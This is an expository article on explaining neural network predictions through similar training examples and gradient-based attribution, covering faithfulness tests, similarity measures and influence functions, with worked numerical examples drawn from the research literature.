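# Explaining neural network predictions by similar examples and by backpropagation: methods, faithfulness and failures

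## What the two kinds of explanation claim, and what makes one faithful

A neural network that classifies text or images returns a label and a probability, but no reason for either. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply the reason, usually by running a second procedure on the trained network. Two families of these procedures explain one prediction at a time. Similarity-based methods show the training examples closest to the new input, by a measure taken from the network. Backpropagation-based methods pass a score backwards from the output through the network and assign a number to each part of the input.

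*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for language, illustrates both kinds with a film review: "This movie is great. I love it." A sentiment classifier, which sorts text into positive, negative and neutral, labels it positive. A similarity-based explanation lists training reviews, such as "The movie is awesome" and "The TV show is great". A backpropagation-based explanation gives every word in the review a score, and "great" and "love" might score highest. The first explanation assumes that the network reasons similarly about inputs that it represents similarly. The second is based on the idea that a slight change to an important word would change the output a lot.

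### Inside the classifier

The classifier learns from a training set of reviews with their correct labels. It splits each review into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using adjustable weights and passes the result to the next. The network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations it computes for that input there.

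The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 4 for positive, 1 for neutral and 0 for negative. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. During training, the loss measures how badly the network did on an example. It is often minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label, which is about 0.066 here if the correct label is positive. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss.

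Both kinds of explanation can use gradients, but of different quantities. Here $x_i$ denotes the embedding of token $i$, $f_c$ the logit of class $c$, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss.

- The input gradient, $\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)$, holds the weights fixed. It gives the change in the output for a tiny change in the input, and there is one such vector for each token.
- The parameter gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(x, y)$, holds the example and its label $y$ fixed. It gives the change in the loss for a tiny change in the weights, with one entry for every weight in the network.

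The input gradient is the raw material of attribution, the practice of giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. The parameter gradient serves to compare examples. A training step of size $\eta$ on example $z'$ moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla_\theta L(z')$, and so changes the loss on another example $z$ by roughly

$$-\eta \, \nabla_\theta L(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z').$$

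If the dot product is large and positive, learning from $z'$ also improves the prediction on $z$. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes this dot product as a common way to estimate how a training example affected a prediction. The dot product can also measure how similar two examples are. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) compares several similarity measures, including the cosine of the angle between two parameter gradients.

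The survey by Lyu and colleagues sorts more than 110 methods into five categories, two of which are the families above. Of the other three, analysis of model-internal structures looks at parts of the network such as single neurons or attention weights (the numbers that set how much one token's vector draws on the others). Counterfactual intervention changes something, for instance by masking the word "great", and measures the effect on the output. Self-explanatory models produce an explanation, such as a written sentence, along with the prediction. Similarity-based and backpropagation-based methods are both post-hoc (they work on a prediction already made), white-box (they need access to the network's internals) and local (they explain one prediction, not the network's general behaviour). The first explain a prediction by examples and the second by features of the input. Lyu and colleagues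 decline to say which category is the most faithful, because the methods within each vary too much.

### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

Faithfulness and plausibility don't imply each other, as Lyu and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A printout of every weight in the classifier would be perfectly faithful, but no reader could understand it. If readers were instead asked which words decided their own answer, and were given those words back as the explanation, they would find it entirely convincing even though it contained no information about the network.

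Real cases are less absurd and harder to spot. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work showing that sentiment classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model, can learn from IMDB film reviews to ignore most of the text when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". Suppose a review with such a rating also calls the film wonderful. A heat map, which colours each token by its score, would satisfy most readers if it highlighted "wonderful", but it would be wrong. A heat map that highlighted only the rating would be right, though a reader who expected the classifier to weigh the prose might well blame the method. When an explanation looks odd, either the network works oddly or the explanation is wrong about it, and examining the explanation more closely won't settle which.

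Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the dangerous ones. In an experiment that the survey describes, Pruthi and colleagues trained a network to predict people's occupations while putting minimal attention weight on "he" and "she", but the network still used those words. Anyone who read the attention weights as an explanation would have concluded that the network had no gender bias.

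Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the network's computation would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. Their approval measures plausibility. Agreement with experts does not establish faithfulness either. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its images. The detector could use the timestamp and still agree with the doctors on most diagnoses, so a heat map that matched the doctors' reasoning would not be evidence of how the detector made its predictions.

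Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out users' success as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking heat maps and make better decisions, even though the explanations have nothing to do with the classifier's computation. They rule out correct labels as evidence too, because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Their remaining principles are that evaluators should state which property they are measuring, and that models advertised as "inherently interpretable" should face the same tests as any other.

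People can still take part in an experiment by trying to predict the network's output from the explanation. Researchers then compare these predictions with the network's actual output. Lyu and colleagues accept such tests with reservations, because a person may fail to understand an explanation even if it is faithful, and people find it hard to set aside their own view of the right label.

### Why a test can disprove faithfulness but not prove it

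Researchers therefore test faithfulness without relying on opinion, by checking for properties that a faithful explanation should have. Replacing the trained weights with random ones should change the explanation, and deleting the tokens with the highest scores should change the network's output. Lyu and colleagues treat checks of the first kind as necessary but not sufficient, so failing one counts against a method, while passing one only adds some confidence. For example, a method could assign scores using a random-number generator seeded with the network's weights. New weights would produce new scores, so the method would pass the first check even though its scores are noise.

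Jacovi and Goldberg trace the existing tests to three assumptions:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
2. On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method whose explanations differ between two near-identical inputs with the same output is then unfaithful.
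3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Deleting the parts with high scores should then change the decision.

One counterexample is enough for a refutation. Confirmation would take a very large number of cases, perhaps every possible input.

But the refutations hold only if the assumptions do, and Lyu and colleagues reject the first. Two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps, so they need different explanations. They also doubt the second assumption, since a network could recognise one photograph of a cat by its body and a near-identical photograph by its ears. The third fails when words interact, as in "not great".

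A stricter test uses networks for which the important tokens are known in advance. Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial tokens into reviews so that these tokens alone determined the label, then trained networks on a mixture of altered and ordinary reviews. They confirmed that the networks reached almost 100% accuracy on reviews where only the inserted tokens could reveal the label. They then scored each explanation method by the share of its top-ranked tokens that were inserted ones. One method, gradient times input, takes the dot product of each input gradient with the token's embedding. Its score depended on both the network and the rule that set the label, so a perfect score in one case may not hold in another. It scored 1.0 on an LSTM, an older type of language network, when a single token decided the label, but only 0.35 on an LSTM when the rule involved two tokens in IMDB reviews.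 On BERT it never scored above 0.59.

Results like these support Jacovi and Goldberg's view that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a determined critic will find them.

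### No agreed definition, and four different questions

Researchers have not agreed on a scale for measuring degrees of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition in 2020, and Lyu and colleagues found none in 2024. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure is a proxy with its own assumptions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a reasonable working principle, one of several in the field, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

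Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, diagnose the problem most precisely, calling the requirement "incompletely specified". In the running example, either "great" or "love" might be enough by itself to keep the review positive. An explanation that names only "great" would then do well on sufficiency, because that word alone preserves the prediction, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the prediction survives without it. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also reverse the ranking given by a third measure, which compares predicted with observed changes in the output. They advise deciding first what the explanation is supposed to claim, then picking the measure that fits the explanation's use.

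They work this out only for word scores and selected passages, but a list of similar training reviews has the same gap. Nothing in the list tells a reader whether the reviews merely resemble the input or produced the prediction. Across the two families, a user may want an answer to any of four questions:

1. Which training examples does the model treat as alike?
2. Which training examples caused this behaviour?
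3. Which parts of the input is the output sensitive to?
4. Which parts of the input account for the output's value?

A search for the nearest representations answers the first question. The second is about influence, which is how a prediction would change if a training example were removed or reweighted and the network trained again. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the direct way to measure influence, which is to leave out one example, retrain and compare the predictions. This requires a full training run for each example. The two answers can differ. "The movie is awesome" may be the closest neighbour of the running example, but removing it might change nothing if the network could learn the same thing from a thousand other reviews.

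The third and fourth questions differ even in a model with two features. Let the output be $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with weights $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 2$ and inputs $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 1$. The gradient is the pair of weights, so the output is twenty times as sensitive to the second feature as to the first. But the first feature contributes 5 of the output's 7. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) distinguish sensitivity, which plain gradients measure, from saliency, which is how much each feature contributes to the output and is measured by gradient times input.

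In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested this division on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables and known equations. They used the equations to derive separate reference answers for sensitivity and attribution. They concluded that the families of methods address different questions and are not competing approximations of one true explanation.

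Methods can disagree even when they are meant to answer the same question. In one film review that Bastings and colleagues ran through BERT, the token "eastwood" ranked highest by gradient size, lowest by gradient times input, and in the middle by integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input. The first two rankings can be expected to differ, because gradient size measures sensitivity and gradient times input measures saliency. But gradient times input and integrated gradients are both meant to answer the fourth question, so a developer who wanted to know whether the classifier had learned to favour certain names would have got two different answers.

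## Finding similar training examples: the procedure and the choice of similarity measure

To explain a prediction by similar training examples, a developer needs the trained network, its training set and a way to compare two vectors. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, describe the procedure for text classifiers, and it works the same way for images and tables:

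1. After training, run every training example through the network and store its representation at a chosen layer, along with its label.
2. Run the new input through the network and take its representation at the same layer.
3. Compute the similarity between that vector and each stored one, and sort the training examples by it.
4. Show the *k* most similar examples with their labels.

Sun and colleagues add that researchers view these neighbours as the training examples that contributed most to the prediction, although the four steps measure only closeness.

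The stored vectors must all have the same length, but texts vary in length, so developers combine each text's token vectors into one, for instance by averaging them or by keeping the largest value in each position. Storing 25,000 reviews as vectors of 768 four-byte numbers takes only about 77 megabytes. The search itself can become slow with a very large training set. Locality-sensitive hashing speeds it up by sorting vectors into buckets, so that similar vectors tend to land together and the new input only has to be compared exactly with the vectors in its own bucket. However, this can miss a true neighbour that landed in a different bucket.

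There is no principled rule for choosing *k*. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (2025) describes a system that shows clinicians the ten study participants nearest to a patient and how those participants' cognitive scores changed over up to six years. The researchers chose ten heuristically. Explanation by example is used in medical imaging, among other fields, but *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, describes it as "still evolving".

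Lyu and colleagues give several reasons why similarity-based methods are appealing. People already justify decisions by analogy, as doctors do when they recall past cases. The methods are easy to implement, since they need no retraining and no altered data. They work with any similarity measure and any neural network, because every network computes representations. Lyu and colleagues also cite studies in which people rated some of these explanations as more understandable and trustworthy than alternatives, though such ratings concern plausibility rather than faithfulness.

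*Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) reports that simply supplying the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, and that users may not see why the case is relevant. *Opening the black box of machine learning in radiology* (2020) offers guidance for interpreting a list of neighbouring scans. If the nearby cases share the predicted diagnosis, the reader can have high confidence in it. If their diagnoses are mixed, confidence should be low. If there are no nearby cases, the training was insufficient for this patient.

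### From hidden activations to a vote among neighbours

Caruana and colleagues published the basic idea in 1999, in *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods*. Their method finds the training cases whose hidden activations in a trained network are most similar to those of a new case. Comparing the inputs directly would be simpler, but Lyu and colleagues point out that the explanation would then be independent of the model, because two reviews share the same words whichever network processes them. Lyu and colleagues describe the 1999 paper's contribution as theoretical, so it gives no evidence either way about faithfulness. They also cite the paper for the basic limitation that the user learns which cases are close together in the network's space, but not how the network came to arrange them that way.

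In the same year, a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology started on a different version, which compared input features but weighted each one by its importance to the network. In one scheme they set a feature to zero, recorded how much the network's output changed, and averaged this over the training set. If a network priced houses mainly by location, the search would then favour houses in similar locations. The neighbours therefore depend on the network, but only through one number per feature. The group compared four weighting schemes and found that the best one varied by dataset. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, rediscovered this work when they checked 1,102 search results for systems that explain a network by pairing it with a separate case-retrieval module. They found only 21 such systems. They complain that most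 later papers overlook the need for comparisons like the Korean group's, and that hardly anyone tests the explanations on users.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, extended the search to every layer and let the neighbours decide the prediction. At each layer $\lambda$, their algorithm finds the *k* training examples with the highest cosine similarity to the input and collects their labels in $\Omega_\lambda$. For each candidate label $j$ it then counts the neighbours, over all $l$ layers, that have some other label:

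$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{ i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \}\right|$$

This count is the nonconformity of the label. To see how large a count is normal, the algorithm also computes it for the correct labels of held-out calibration examples. $p_j$ is the share of calibration examples with a count of at least $\alpha(x, j)$. The algorithm predicts the label with the largest $p_j$ and reports that value as the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is one minus the second-largest $p_j$.

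Suppose a network has three layers and two classes, and *k* is 5. If 3 of the 5 neighbours are positive at the lowest layer, 4 at the middle one and all 5 at the top, the nonconformity is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 for the positive label and 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 for the negative label. If 40 of 100 calibration examples have a nonconformity of 3 or more and only one has a nonconformity of 12 or more, the algorithm predicts positive, with credibility 0.40 and confidence 0.99. The negative label is very unlikely, but the training data support the positive one only moderately well.

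Papernot and McDaniel tested the algorithm on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, with *k* = 75. Its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks'. When they fed letters to the digit classifier, the average credibility was 6%, while the ordinary softmax probability averaged 33%. So the neighbours help to recognise inputs unlike the training data.

Whether the neighbours explain the prediction depends on the classifier. In the modified classifier, the neighbours' labels determine the output, so listing them is a faithful account of the vote, though not of how the layers produced the representations. The original network agrees with the modified classifier on most labels, but it computes its output from weighted activations, without looking up any training examples.

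The paper's evidence on interpretability is a single case. A widely used image classifier had given the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, and earlier researchers had presented this as an example of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images from the last hidden layer. Seven showed black basketball players and three showed white ones, often with a ball in the air that resembled the football. When they cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket", and the ten neighbours were images of white tennis players on green lawns, dressed in white and with a hand raised. They conjectured that the ball had contributed to the original prediction, perhaps alongside skin colour.

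The conjecture is reasonable, but most of the support for it comes from the cropping, which is an intervention on the input. The neighbours add less support than they seem to. Papernot and McDaniel searched only among training images of the predicted class, so they were bound to find basketball players. Those images also resembled the photograph in several ways, including the ball, the position of the arms and the white clothes, and we can't tell from them which resemblance the network used.

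### Conformity, and scores for single words

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, brought the method to text and used it to get round that last problem. They define the conformity score as the share of neighbours, over all layers, that belong to the predicted class. They then delete one word at a time and measure how far the score drops. With $c(y \mid x)$ for the conformity of prediction $y$ and $x_{-i}$ for the text without word $i$, the importance of the word is

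$$g(w_i) = c(y \mid x) - c(y \mid x_{-i}).$$

This method is called conformity leave-one-out. One of their networks had five layers to search, which gives 375 neighbours at *k* = 75. If 350 of the full review's neighbours are positive, and deleting "great" reduces that to 250, the score falls from 0.93 to 0.67 and "great" gets an importance of 0.27.

In the image version, Papernot and McDaniel give each stored example its label from the dataset, while Wallace and colleagues give it the network's own prediction. This small difference matters for explanation because the two labels differ wherever the network gets a training example wrong. A reader who wants to understand the network should probably see both labels, since a neighbour that the network misclassifies can support a prediction that the neighbour's dataset label contradicts.

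Replacing the softmax with neighbours changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on all six of their text tasks. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, for example, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 81.0%. They then compared the conformity word scores on film reviews with two alternatives: the drop in the softmax probability when a word is missing (confidence leave-one-out), and gradient times input. The reviews averaged about 20 words, of which conformity highlighted 3.65, confidence 5.79 and the gradient 5.32. The extra words were often ones a human reader would consider irrelevant, such as "fiction" in "an intelligent fiction about learning through cultural clash".

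Wallace and colleagues also built 66 positive examples with phrases like "terribly impressive" and ranked the words in each from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 by gradient and 1.68 by confidence, at or near the most negative, but 7.9 by conformity. They conclude that conformity accounts for the word's meaning in context.

But the network may have treated "terribly" as a sign of a bad review and reached the right label because "impressive" outweighed it. If so, the low ranks were correct and conformity hid a flaw. Another weakness of the comparison is that conformity scores describe the modified classifier and the other scores describe the original one, so the methods could disagree and all be right. Lyu and colleagues dismiss the evaluation as irrelevant to faithfulness because it checks the explanations against human perception.

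That verdict is a little harsh on one experiment, which judged the rankings against a pattern in the data rather than a reader's taste. The sentence-pair dataset has known artifacts, meaning words that happen to predict the label. For example, "nobody" tends to appear when the two sentences contradict each other. Conformity leave-one-out ranked "nobody" as the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction. It also ranked most of the other artifacts highly, while confidence leave-one-out sometimes ranked them fifth or sixth. A network could use such a pattern, but Wallace and colleagues did not separately establish that theirs did.

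Conformity leave-one-out can also miss important words when a text makes the same point several times. If a review praises the film in four different ways, deleting any one of them hardly changes the representation, so no word gets a high score. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the trade-off for a method that rarely highlights the wrong word.

### Retrieving phrases with SelfExplain

A reader may not see what makes two long reviews similar. *SelfExplain* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) retrieves phrases instead. It uses a grammatical parser to cut every training sentence into phrases, represents each phrase by the average of its word embeddings, and stores these vectors. For a new sentence, a layer in the network finds the phrases whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the representation of the whole sentence. This layer is part of the network during training.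 It predicts the label from a weighted sum of the retrieved phrases, and its loss is added to the main one, so training pushes the network towards retrieving phrases that indicate the label. The phrase vectors change during training, so the store has to be refreshed regularly.

Rajagopal and colleagues call the retrieved phrases "influential", but the phrase layer selects them by similarity and does not estimate what would happen without them. A separate linear layer computes the final prediction directly from the sentence representation, without using the phrases. The two layers gave the same label on every test sentence, which shows that the phrases indicate the predicted class but not that the linear layer relied on anything like them.

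The retrieved phrases seem to convey mostly class. For a negative review that reads "suffers from the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative", the layer retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed", which are typical of bad reviews but have nothing to do with narrative.

Rajagopal and colleagues evaluated the system in several ways:

- They trained a second classifier to predict the sentiment from the explanation alone. It reached an accuracy of 0.93 with two retrieved phrases, against 0.90 with the full text and 0.81 with the words that received the most attention. Since the network picks phrases typical of the class it has in mind, a high score is to be expected, and it doesn't show that the phrases played a part in the decision.
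- Fourteen graduate students in computer science rated explanations for 50 sentences. They judged SelfExplain's to justify the prediction better than the baselines did (a gain of 32%) and to be easier to understand (29%). Both are measures of plausibility.
- Three people tried to predict the network's output for 16 sentences, with and without the explanation, and did 22% better with it. This test does bear on faithfulness. But Lyu and colleagues object that the paper gives only the improvement and not the scores themselves, and 16 sentences is very few.

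The judges in the second and third experiments also saw phrases from the input, which another layer of the network ranks by contribution. So we can't tell how much of either gain came from the retrieved phrases.

### Why the measure changes the answer

All these systems use a particular layer and measure, usually cosine similarity, without testing many others. Yet both choices can change which examples a user sees. For two representations $a$ and $b$, the common measures are:

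- squared Euclidean distance, $\|a - b\|^2$, where smaller means more similar;
- the dot product, $a \cdot b$, which grows both when the vectors point the same way and when they are long;
- cosine similarity, $\dfrac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$, which ignores length and compares only direction.

Suppose the test input has the representation (1, 1). One training example of the same class has the representation (0.9, 1.1), and another of a different class has (5, 1).

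| Measure | Same class, (0.9, 1.1) | Other class, (5, 1) | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2 | 6 | other class |
| Cosine | 0.995 | 0.832 | same class |
| Squared distance | 0.02 | 16 | same class |

The dot product ranks the wrong-looking example first only because its vector is long. Cosine and distance agree here, but they can disagree. A third example at (3, 3) points in the same direction as the test input, so its cosine of 1 would rank it first, but its squared distance of 8 would put it well behind (0.9, 1.1). If a developer first scales all vectors to length one, the three measures give the same ranking.

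The vectors to compare can also be parameter gradients. These depend on a label, so the method uses the dataset's label for a training example and the predicted label for the test input. What this adds is easiest to see in a classifier with a single layer of weights. Let $r$ be the error vector of an example, that is, the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The cosine of two parameter gradients then splits into two factors:

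$$\cos(r, r') \cdot \cos(x, x')$$

The first factor compares the errors, and the second is the ordinary similarity of the inputs. The test input has probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 for positive, neutral and negative. Its predicted label is positive, so its error vector is (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017). A training review labelled positive, with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, has the error vector (−0.20, 0.15, 0.05), and the cosine between the two vectors is almost 1. A review labelled negative, with probabilities 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80, has the error vector (0.15, 0.05, −0.20), and its cosine with the test input's vector is −0.51. If both reviews had a similarity of 0.95 to the test input, the first would score 0.95 and the second −0.49. The first factor can be negative only when the training label differs from the predicted label.

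### Fourteen measures and three tests

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues compared 14 of these measures. They used two image, two text and two tabular datasets, and trained both neural networks and logistic regression (a model with a single layer of weights). They repeated the experiment ten times for each model, each time training on a sample of the data and explaining 500 test inputs. Nine of the measures came from applying each of the three above to the raw input, the last hidden layer, and all hidden layers joined into one vector. The other five measures, including influence functions, used parameter gradients. Influence functions estimate a training example's influence without retraining.

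They put each measure through three tests:

- *Model randomization.* Rank the training examples by similarity, once with the trained network and once with a network that has random weights. The two rankings should have a correlation near zero.
- *Identical class.* The most similar training example should belong to the class that the network predicted.
- *Identical subclass.* Merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train on those. For a correct prediction, the most similar example should still come from the same original class. If cats and frogs are now both in class A, a cat should retrieve a cat.

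These are the results for eight of the measures, with the share of successes averaged over datasets and models:

| Measure | Randomization | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, raw input | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance, last layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
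| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Dot product of parameter gradients | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of parameter gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of parameter gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. The averages slightly favor it because they do not all cover the same models. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the figures for the last layer come only from the seven neural networks. On those seven, the gradient cosine still finds an example of the same class 99% of the time, but for the same subclass it averages 0.72, slightly below the 0.74 for cosine over all layers.

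Large norms explain most of the failures. Suppose that a good example $i$ points in exactly the direction of the test input $t$. Its dot product with $t$ is then $\|t\| \, \|i\|$, the most it can be. A bad example $j$ has the dot product $\|t\| \, \|j\| \cos(t, j)$, and so beats it whenever

$$\|i\| < \|j\| \cos(t, j).$$

A long enough vector therefore has the largest dot product whenever its cosine is above zero. In the small example above, the left side is 1.42 and the right side is 4.24. Influence functions have the same weakness because they can be written as dot products of transformed gradients. On a dataset of small photographs, Hanawa and colleagues found that these measures repeatedly selected the few images with very large norms, whatever the class of the test image. Gradients tend to be long where the network's error is large, so the user ends up seeing unusual training examples.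 Using the cosine instead removes this effect. On handwritten digits, that change alone raised the success of influence functions on the same-class test from 0.09 to 0.82.

The choice of layer involves a different trade-off. The last layer feeds the classification directly, and training does little to preserve distinctions there that the label does not need. In MobileNetV2, the largest network in the study, last-layer cosine found a photograph of the same class every time, but after the classes had been merged it found one of the same original class only 32% of the time. Using all layers raised this to 71%. But the joined vector includes early layers, which probably preserve much of the input even when their weights are random. On the handwritten digits, the rankings from the trained and the random network had a correlation of 0.78.

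### What the three tests can tell

Only the randomization test concerns faithfulness, and Hanawa and colleagues present it as a minimal requirement. They also applied it leniently, passing last-layer cosine even though its correlation reached 0.60 on one of the tabular datasets, where an untrained model would have produced much of the same ranking. The correlation for gradient cosine stayed within 0.07 of zero throughout.

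The other two tests concern plausibility, as Hanawa and colleagues say. They argue that people stop trusting an algorithm once they see it make a mistake, and that "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" looks like a mistake. This is a good reason to avoid such explanations in a product, but it doesn't show that they are unfaithful. A network may well represent some cat photographs more like dogs than like other cats, and a developer looking for errors would want to know that. The gradient cosine also has an advantage on the same-class test that has little to do with the network's reasoning, because it uses the labels and the representation measures do not. The labels don't account for all of its success, however, since the error factor alone did no better than chance at finding the right subclass.

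The subclass test also assumes that the network still represents the original classes differently after they have been merged. Hanawa and colleagues checked this by plotting the representations. The clusters were fairly clear for the digits and for one text dataset, but vague for the photographs and the news headlines. A poor score on the photographs or headlines could therefore be due to the network rather than the similarity measure.

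One test headline shows that a similar training example can look convincing yet provide little evidence about the model. The network correctly classified "kerry widens lead in california, poll finds (reuters)" as world news. Gradient cosine retrieved a very close match, "reuters poll: bush holds two-point lead over kerry (reuters)", also labelled world news. But plain cosine on the words of the input retrieved the same headline without using the network. Last-layer cosine retrieved a story about a hurricane approaching the Bahamas and Florida, labelled science and technology. That story may be better evidence of how this network, which had only 27,000 weights and an accuracy of 80%, arranged the news, even though most readers would call it a bad explanation.

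The recommended measure is also hard to use on large models because the gradients take up so much storage. MobileNetV2 has 2.2 million weights, and storing its parameter gradients for the 5,000 training photographs would take about 44 gigabytes. Current language models have thousands of times as many weights, so a developer would have to compress the gradients or restrict them to a few layers, and Hanawa and colleagues tested neither approach. Last-layer cosine needs only forward passes, so it is often the practical choice for a large model. Anyone who uses it can run the same search on the raw inputs as a control. If both searches return the same neighbours, those neighbours are not evidence of what the network learned.

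## Whether similar training examples caused the prediction

Even when the neighbouring training examples reflect what the network learned, they may not have caused the prediction. They also don't show why training placed them near the input, or which part of the input the output depends on. Researchers have studied the causal question most, because they can answer it by retraining the network without the example.

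### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining once for every example is impractical with a large network, so researchers usually estimate influence with influence functions, a tool from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set out the derivation in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* Suppose training has minimised the average loss over $N$ examples and arrived at the weights $\theta^*$. Now give one example, $z_k$, a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

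$$\theta_{\varepsilon} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z_k, \theta)$$

At a minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Expanding that condition around $\theta^*$ gives the approximate shift in the weights, $-\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z_k, \theta^*)$. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the test loss turns it into a change in the test loss. The influence of $z_k$ is that change per unit of $\varepsilon$:

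$$I(z_{\text{test}}, z_k) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_k, \theta^*)$$

- $\nabla_\theta L(z_k, \theta^*)$ is the parameter gradient of the training example. It gives the strength and direction of the example's pull on the weights.
- $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Where the curvature is high, the training data as a whole hold the weights firmly in place, and the inverse $H^{-1}$ makes the shift small. Where the data barely constrain the weights, the same pull moves them a long way.
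- $\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^*)$ gives the effect of a small shift in the weights on the test loss.

A negative influence means extra weight on the example lowers the test loss, so the example helps. Removing the example amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$, which is predicted to change the test loss by $-I/N$. Without $H$, the formula reduces to the negative dot product of two parameter gradients.

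The formula can be checked on a model with a single weight $\theta$, which it predicts for every input. Its loss on a value $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, so training sets $\theta$ to the average of the training values. In this example, 100 training values have an average of 4, one of them is 9, and the test value is 3. The Hessian is 1, and the gradients are 4 − 9 = −5 for the training value 9 and 4 − 3 = 1 for the test value. The influence of the 9 is therefore +5. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will change the test loss by −0.05, and retraining without it changes the loss by −0.049.

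If the training set is just 1, 2 and 9, the average is still 4 and every term in the formula is the same, but the predicted change is −1.67. The test loss was only 0.5, so it cannot fall that far. Retraining moves $\theta$ to 1.5, past the test value, and the loss rises by 0.625. The estimate has the wrong sign because removing one value out of three is a large change.

### Where the approximation fails

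The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that the network has reached it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* that modern networks violate both conditions. The Hessian may then have no inverse. The usual fix, called damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal, but this also changes the answer. In addition, the Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it.

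*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) cites Basu and colleagues (2021) and Bae and colleagues (2022), among others, for the finding that influence functions sometimes predict the results of retraining poorly when a deep network has not converged. Bae and colleagues attribute this partly to how far a retrained network can drift from the original. They found that influence functions better match the effect of removing an example while penalising the network for departing from its original predictions. An influence function can therefore estimate that effect fairly well without accurately predicting what would happen if a developer deleted the example and retrained.

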